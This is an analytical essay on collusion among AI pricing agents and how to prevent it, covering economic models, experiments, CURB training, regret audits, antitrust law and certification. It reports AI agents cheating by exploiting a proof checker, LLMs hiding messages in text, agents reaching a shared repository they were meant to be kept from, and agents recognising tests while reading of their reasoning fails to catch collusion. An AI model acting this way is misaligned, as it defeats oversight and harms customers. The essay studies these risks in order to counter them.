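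Researchers told 100 DeepMind agents not to cheat, but 14 per cent did, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through the library to all the remaining problems. About a quarter of the agents opposed the cheating by checking the fake proofs, filing complaints or refusing to continue with the task.

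The objectors could detect cheating and identify who was responsible, which is usually what makes punishment difficult, but the researchers had given them no way to make cheating unprofitable. Refusing to work took nothing away from the cheats, and a complaint could hurt them only if somebody acted on it. Nobody was monitoring the complaint box, as noted by skybrian, who posted excerpts from the paper on a forum.

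In Tirole's model, a supervisor has to be paid to report. Some language-model agents report without payment, though this depends heavily on the model. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in teams with a peer that cheated. Claude Opus mentioned the cheating in at least 90 per cent of its final reports and Claude Sonnet in 87 per cent, but the other models did so in at most 20 per cent. Telling agents to expect an auditor raised the overall rate from 29 to 31 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

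## Weakening punishment that harms outsiders

The DeepMind agents that objected to cheating had no way to make it unprofitable. The people who set up such systems can do more, because they decide which agents meet, what each one can observe and what it is rewarded for. With the right choices, they can keep the threat that agents pose to one another small.

### Drexler's argument

In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), Eric Drexler disputed the idea that highly capable AI systems would inevitably collude against the people using them. He proposed having many systems suggest plans and criticise one another's, and argued that collusion among them would require conditions that developers can avoid.

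One condition is that the systems are similar. A plot to deceive people succeeds only if every system able to expose it stays silent, which is harder to arrange among systems with different training, knowledge and tasks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, warns that agents that look separate may run on the same few models and so behave alike. Using different models may not be enough either, since mixing them did not reliably lower prices in Lee's experiment.

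Drexler would also give the systems little shared history. A system that meets another only once cannot punish it later or learn what to expect from it. But copies of one model may have the same expectations without ever having met, and agents can learn about past interactions from other sources. In *Sticky Collusion*, sellers that had lost their memories read the last price in the public trade record.

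Developers can also restrict communication between agents, though this may not prevent coordination. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which language models hid messages inside ordinary-looking text. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, add that agents might coordinate through the timing or order of their actions. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared software repository. Pricing programs can coordinate through their prices alone.

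Finally, developers can reward a system for exposing another. If a seller in the two-price game receives a one-time bonus for breaking a grim-trigger arrangement, the bonus must exceed 31 at δ = 0.9, and 391 at δ = 0.99, to make undercutting worthwhile. More patient agents therefore need a larger reward to turn against each other. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents able to make binding commitments could use them for threats, which might include threats against informers.

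None of these objections shows that collusion is inevitable, which is the claim Drexler set out to refute. But they mean that a developer has to keep checking that each condition holds. Who can do so depends on who governs the agents. For example, a company can erase the memories of its own agents but not those of agents run by others. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority.

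### Shorter horizons and less memory

Grim trigger deters undercutting in the two-price game only when δ is at least 5/9, so one remedy is to make the next round matter less, which customers could do by buying less often. If they bought ten days' supply at a time, the shops would compete once every ten days, and a daily δ of 0.9 would become 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is too low for any threat to keep both shops at High.

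Sealed bids help for a different reason. Idowu and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer's argument that bidders in an open, ascending auction can signal to one another and immediately punish a deviation. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others and win the contract before they can respond.

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs earned much less when they were impatient. Telling a language model to be impatient is less dependable. This instruction lowered the prices set by DeepSeek-R1 agents, but a milder one barely changed the prices set by GPT-4.

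A short horizon would also harm the two laboratories whose programs share a server, because the programs would start flooding it again. A seller that ignores the future has less reason to give customers good service.

Removing memory has a similar effect. A program that cannot remember yesterday's prices cannot punish yesterday's price cut. Calvano and colleagues' programs without memory earned little more than the competitive profit. But such a program also could not remember which supplier delivered on time, or that it still owed a rival a day of penance.

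Neither remedy prevents collusion that benefits the agents within a single round. The agents that accepted each other's work without the log earned more in every episode by doing so, regardless of what happened later.

### Making rivals harder to watch

Sellers can punish only the price cuts they notice. In 1993 the Danish competition authority seems to have accidentally made price cuts easier to notice. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard (1997) describe the case in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case*. To encourage competition, the authority collected and published the prices that individual firms were actually charging for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions.

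Within a year, average prices for those grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent. The economists found that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase, and concluded that publication had weakened competition between the firms. A firm that might once have offered a secret discount now had to expect its rivals to read about it.

This was one industry, and nobody forced a firm to cut its price to see whether the others would punish it. Still, the increase is what the theory of monitoring predicts. The European Commission has acted on similar reasoning. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which container shipping companies had been publicly announcing future price increases. The Commission made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions but did not fine them.

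Hiding information also weakens collusion among programs, but only partly. Calzolari and colleagues' Q-learning programs still earned about three quarters of the extra profit available from collusion when they saw only a noisy market price.

Delaying the information may achieve even less. If a shop in the two-price game learns of an undercut only after *k* days, the undercutter earns 15 on each of those days, and grim trigger deters undercutting only if δᵏ is at least 5/9. At δ = 0.9, a delay of six days is enough to make undercutting worthwhile. For a shop that discounts the future by only 5 per cent a year, the delay would have to be more than eleven years. Delay should work better where sellers come and go, or where old prices are hard to interpret.

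Hiding prices from rivals can also hide them from auditors and from customers, who need to see them. Poor observation does harm even where no outsider suffers. Two honest laboratories would lose as much from mistaken punishments as the shops did from price wars set off by bad luck.

### New partners and human sellers

Changing partners makes it harder to punish the agent that cheated. In Arslan and colleagues' experiment, profits were lower when partners changed, but mostly for reasons other than weaker punishment. Frequent changes also break up relationships that customers want to keep, such as one between a manufacturer and a reliable supplier.

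Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents new names regularly so that they cannot form stable partnerships. Elsewhere they warn that agents can escape sanctions by changing identities. A platform could avoid this conflict by hiding names from the other agents while keeping its own permanent record.

Bringing in people can also unsettle a group of programs. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) studied this in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, using a model where *N* sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to supply. Prices run from 0 to 1, and the cheapest seller gets the customer. The AI sellers start in an equilibrium of the repeated game, and such an equilibrium can keep the price at 1. One seller then hands its pricing to a person who uses a no-regret strategy, which does at least as well in the long run as any fixed price.

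Suppose the person takes over from the least profitable of ten sellers. That seller earned at most 0.1 a round, a tenth of the highest possible price. Since it was in equilibrium, it could not have gained by switching strategy, so the person also earns about 0.1 at most. The rivals' lowest price can therefore be above 0.5 no more than a fifth of the time, because otherwise a steady price of 0.5 would have earned the person more. Applying the same limit at every price gives an average market price of at most

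(1 + ln *N*)/*N*,

which is 0.33 for ten sellers. If *M* sellers switch, the limit is *M*/e^(*M* − 1), or about 0.09 for five of them, and this holds whatever strategies the remaining sellers use.

The first result depends on which seller switches. The price can stay close to 1 if the most profitable seller switches, or if the AI sellers know about the person and settle on a new equilibrium. Collina and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which prices rose as more sellers used pricing agents, which fits their theory. But people may be poorly suited to breaking up a cartel, since they often cooperated more readily than the Q-learning programs in Kasberger and colleagues' experiments. A person who did follow a no-regret strategy would also flood the laboratories' shared server.

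### Rewards for reporting

Competition authorities often spare the first cartel member to confess from punishment. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the truck cartel that the European Commission fined 2.93 billion euros in 2016. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros.

When a program sets prices, there may be no agreement to confess. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) to reward price cuts instead of confessions. If a seller cuts its high price and its rivals respond by cutting theirs, the regulator compensates the first seller for its lost revenue.

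In the two-price game, the regulator could top up an undercutter's profit to 10 a day while its rival punished it. The undercutter would earn 15 on the first day and 10 a day from then on, so undercutting would be worthwhile at any δ. Both shops should foresee this and compete from the start, in which case the regulator never has to pay.

It is hard to tell when a rival's price cut is a punishment. Low is the best reply to Low in a single round, so a rival that had never colluded would respond in the same way. The regulator might therefore pay a shop 4 a day for facing ordinary competition. Idowu and colleagues add that agents could take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards, and could file false reports against competitors. A similar scheme for the laboratories would reward the first program to flood their server.

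### Penalising the punishment itself

Sivachandran and Paleja's training method, CURB, makes punishment costly for the program that carries it out. During training, each program tries to maximise an adjusted profit:

adjusted profit = profit − λ × *D*.

*D* measures how differently the program behaves after its rival deviates and after its rival cooperates. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the program's chances of posting each price in the two cases. A program that always posts High has a *D* of 0. Tit-for-tat has a *D* of 1, because it always posts High after High and Low after Low. A program that posts Low 20 per cent of the time after High and 70 per cent of the time after Low has a *D* of 0.5. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

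A threat that deters a profitable deviation has to involve some minimum change in behaviour. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that *D* must be at least

ε = (1 − δ) × (loss from punishment) / (range of possible profits).

For grim trigger in the two-price game at δ = 0.9, the loss is 40 and profits range from 2 to 15, so ε is 4/13, or about 0.31.

Their main theorem covers two sellers whose learning settles on a simple penal code of the kind Abreu studied. The code contains no punishment if λ is greater than the range of profits divided by (ε − 2α), where α is the error rate of the rule that decides which actions count as deviations. With no errors, meeting this condition in the two-price game would require a λ above 42, nearly three times the largest profit in the table.

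The theorem does not guarantee low prices, since both programs could still learn to post High whatever the other does. CURB therefore also adds five invented rounds to each program's experience every 100 rounds. In these, the program undercuts its rivals, earns the resulting profit and faces no retaliation.

Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB in Calvano and colleagues' market, with 20 runs of three million rounds for each method. They counted a price as a deviation if it was below the median of recent prices. They also trained programs under two platform rules that show customers some sellers more prominently than others. One rule uses current prices, and the other uses both current and past prices.

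| Training | First seller's price | Second seller's price | Share of extra collusive profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.81 | 1.82 | 88% |
| Platform rule, current prices | 1.45 | 1.72 | 7% |
| Platform rule, current and past prices | 1.52 | 1.57 | 4% |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.3% |
| CURB, λ = 0.5 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.2% |

The comparison puts the platform rules at a disadvantage, because the researchers removed the rules before measuring prices, while CURB's effect is meant to remain in the trained program.

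Both parts of CURB mattered. At λ = 0.2, the penalty alone brought profits only part of the way down to the competitive level, and the false experience alone had little effect. With three sellers, λ had to be 0.5 to bring profits close to that level. CURB also worked when programs chose quantities instead of prices, and when neural networks replaced the tables of estimates. In a forced-deviation test, a program trained with the penalty alone at λ = 0.5 did not respond to its rival's price cut, while an ordinary program lowered its price too.

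These results are good, but the theorem does not explain them. The researchers measured profit in units of the monopoly profit, and on that scale profits in this market vary by about 1. The theorem would therefore require a λ above 1 even in the most favourable case, but the largest they tried was 0.5.

CURB's main drawback is that *D* does not depend on who benefits from a punishment. The laboratories' rule against flooding has a *D* of 1, so CURB would penalise it as heavily as grim trigger between shops. CURB could also penalise competition, because a seller that lowers its price when a rival's cut makes a lower price more profitable also behaves differently after a deviation. Even two sellers that ignored each other could have a positive *D* if a fall in wholesale costs lowered both their prices.

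Sivachandran and Paleja reply that a designer can choose what counts as a deviation and so target only harmful coordination. This requires the designer to know in advance which patterns are harmful. CURB also removes nearly all the collusive profit, so few sellers would install it unless a regulator or platform required them to.

### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

CURB adjusts training, so it can't be applied to language-model agents that have only a prompt. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tried three other measures on pairs of agents built on DeepSeek-V3.1, using Fish and colleagues' market and their two main prompts. The table shows average prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds, with seven runs in each cell.

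| Measure | Competitive price | Price with the profit prompt | Price with the undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Damages deducted from profit | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.38 | 1.33 | 1.29 |

The warning lowered prices with the profit prompt, but prices in most of those runs stayed above the competitive level. Warnings can also backfire. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports on agents built on a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. When told to avoid collusion, these agents raised their average price from 1.67 to 1.90 and made less profit, so customers and sellers were both worse off. Such prompts worked better with GPT-5.4.

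In each round, the agents saw their profit minus damages of φ*X*, where *X* was the seller's accumulated overcharge and φ was a detection probability that rose with the market price. Garra did not tell the agents about the deduction and found no clear sign in their plans that they had noticed it. With the profit prompt, the damages came to less than 5 per cent of profit over the last 50 rounds.

A charge on high prices weakens collusion by making cooperation less valuable. If posting High cost a shop *f* a day in the two-price game, grim trigger would need a δ of at least (5 + *f*)/9. A charge of 1 raises the threshold from 0.56 to 0.67, and a charge of 4 leaves nothing to gain from colluding. Unlike CURB, the charge would not affect the laboratories, because it depends on prices, not retaliation. But the regulator has to know the competitive price, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

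*Collusion Risks* also tested fines, which a second language model imposed as a "warden". The agents' share of the extra profit from collusion fell only from 44 to 39 per cent. The two experiments used different models and fines, so it is unclear why only Garra's fines had much effect.

The third seller chose its prices at random around 1.47, so no threat could deter it. Adding it lowered prices the most, but some of that drop was ordinary competition from having one more seller. Garra did not force any price cuts, so none of these results shows whether the agents became less willing to punish.

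### Auditing regret

An auditor can also look for profits that a seller has passed up, as Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). For each price the seller charged, the auditor calculates how much more another price could have earned in the same rounds, with the rivals' prices unchanged. The total over all these prices is the seller's *calibrated regret*.

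In the two-price game, a shop that posts High while its rival posts High has a regret of 5 a day. If both post Low, neither has any regret. The calculation leaves out how the rival would have responded to a different price, so it exposes enforced collusion, where giving up the 5 makes sense only because of the threat of a response. Collina and colleagues note that if every seller's calibrated regret vanishes, the market becomes fully competitive. The audit uses only the data that a seller's algorithm collects and doesn't require anyone to understand the code.

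Auditing only some of the sellers can miss high prices. In the earlier example of collusion without threats, the no-regret learner was earning as much as it could against its rival's random prices, so it would pass the audit. The other seller would fail, since it averaged 2.25 a day when it could have earned 9.98 a day by always posting a price of 9.98.

A seller can also pass the audit by overstating its costs, as Hartline, Chang Wang and Zhang showed in a 2025 follow-up. In Calvano and colleagues' market, two sellers with a cost of 1 could charge the monopoly price of 1.92 and appear to be competing if the auditor believed their cost was about 1.53. Hartline and colleagues suggest that authorities accept only cost claims that are reasonable for the industry.

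Some high prices involve almost no regret. In the example based on Brown and MacKay's work, the slow seller could have earned 43.95 instead of 43.75 if its rival's price had stayed fixed. An audit that allows for small errors would pass both sellers, although their prices are above the competitive level.

The audit does not show why prices are high either. A program that never learned that undercutting is profitable can fail the audit, as can one that keeps prices high to avoid a price war. The laboratories' programs would also fail, because each could get more work done by flooding the server with requests while the other limited its own. An audit of this kind therefore makes sense only where outsiders would benefit from competition.

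### Why courts look for an agreement

Competition law in the United States and most other large economies prohibits rivals from agreeing to raise prices. A seller that keeps its price high because it expects its rival to match any cut has not necessarily agreed to anything. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

There are practical reasons for this. A court can order managers to stop meeting their competitors, but it can hardly order them to ignore their competitors' prices. Messages and meetings are also easier to prove, since high prices may have innocent causes and a threat that exists only in a manager's head leaves no evidence until someone carries it out.

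Joseph Harrington argued in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) that the problem of evidence is different for software because an authority can examine a program's code, or feed it different price histories and record its responses. He proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms that support high prices by rewarding rivals that keep to them and punishing those that don't, whether or not anyone made an agreement. Forced-deviation tests could supply evidence that an algorithm rewards and punishes rivals in this way.

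Such a law would need to specify which responses it forbids. A program that matches every price cut may be protecting a high price or competing, and customers often benefit when sellers match each other's prices. Harrington suggested studying which features appear in algorithms that learn to collude but not in those that learn to compete. The results for Q-learning programs and language models suggest that these features may differ between kinds of program.

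The best-known American case concerns shared information, not threats. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used competing landlords' private data to help them coordinate rent increases. Under a proposed settlement the department announced in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to generate its recommendations, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. RealPage would also change features that limited rent decreases and accept a monitor. These terms do not address programs that separately learn to punish each other using public prices.

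California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, goes somewhat further. It forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt the price that one recommends. A common pricing algorithm is one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to plead facts that tend to rule out independent action. They must still prove a conspiracy or coercion to win, so two shops that each train their own program would probably fall outside it.

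### Certifying agents before they set prices

*Collusion Risks* argues that AI agents that reason in writing before acting should be tested and certified before they make decisions that affect markets, because neither a company's prompts nor an agent's reasoning can reliably reveal collusion.

To test the second point, the researchers changed the model's internal activity as it wrote. They found the direction of the change by comparing moments that led to higher and lower profits. The agents earned between 1 and 78 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion, depending on the strength and direction of the change. Yet a model that read their reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout. A panel of seven models also failed to detect the shift.

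A certificate would therefore depend on the prices an agent sets and the profits it earns in secret, regularly updated tests. The agent would face copies of itself and opponents known to collude or compete. It would have to price close to the competitive level, so that it could not pass by setting prices so high that it earned little. Changing the prompt template or retraining the model would void the certificate.

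One possible objection the paper answers is that simulated markets are too simple to predict real behaviour. It replies that this would rule out any simulation, and that real markets often have stable competitors and predictable demand, which make collusion easier. But real markets may also have more sellers and less information about rivals, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that both reduced prices.

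Another objection is that people may lawfully do what these agents do. The paper argues that tacit collusion is legal only because people find it difficult, and that AI removes the difficulty. This is plausible for markets with many possible prices, where it is hard to settle on one without talking, but less convincing for simple games, where people cooperate fairly easily when the incentives are strong.

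The paper argues that courts can't distinguish collusion from a naturally expensive market by high prices alone, so adapting existing law to pay more attention to outcomes, as some may favor, would lead them to punish either too few companies or too many. Certification avoids part of this problem because the tester knows the competitive price in a simulated market.

The paper argues against relying on technical safeguards or market pressure, because its agents kept prices high despite randomness and instructions not to collude, and sellers have every reason to buy software that raises their profits. It also argues against waiting for violations to appear, since there may be no evidence to find. But its default assumption that reasoning agents will collude seems too broad if collusion means enforcing high prices, because only one of the nine prompted models that Tran and Yu tested punished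 price cuts.

An agent might also recognise the test, compete while it lasts and raise its prices afterwards. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. It suggests checking the model's internal activity for signs that the model has recognised a test, and changing that activity so that the model behaves as it would in a real market.
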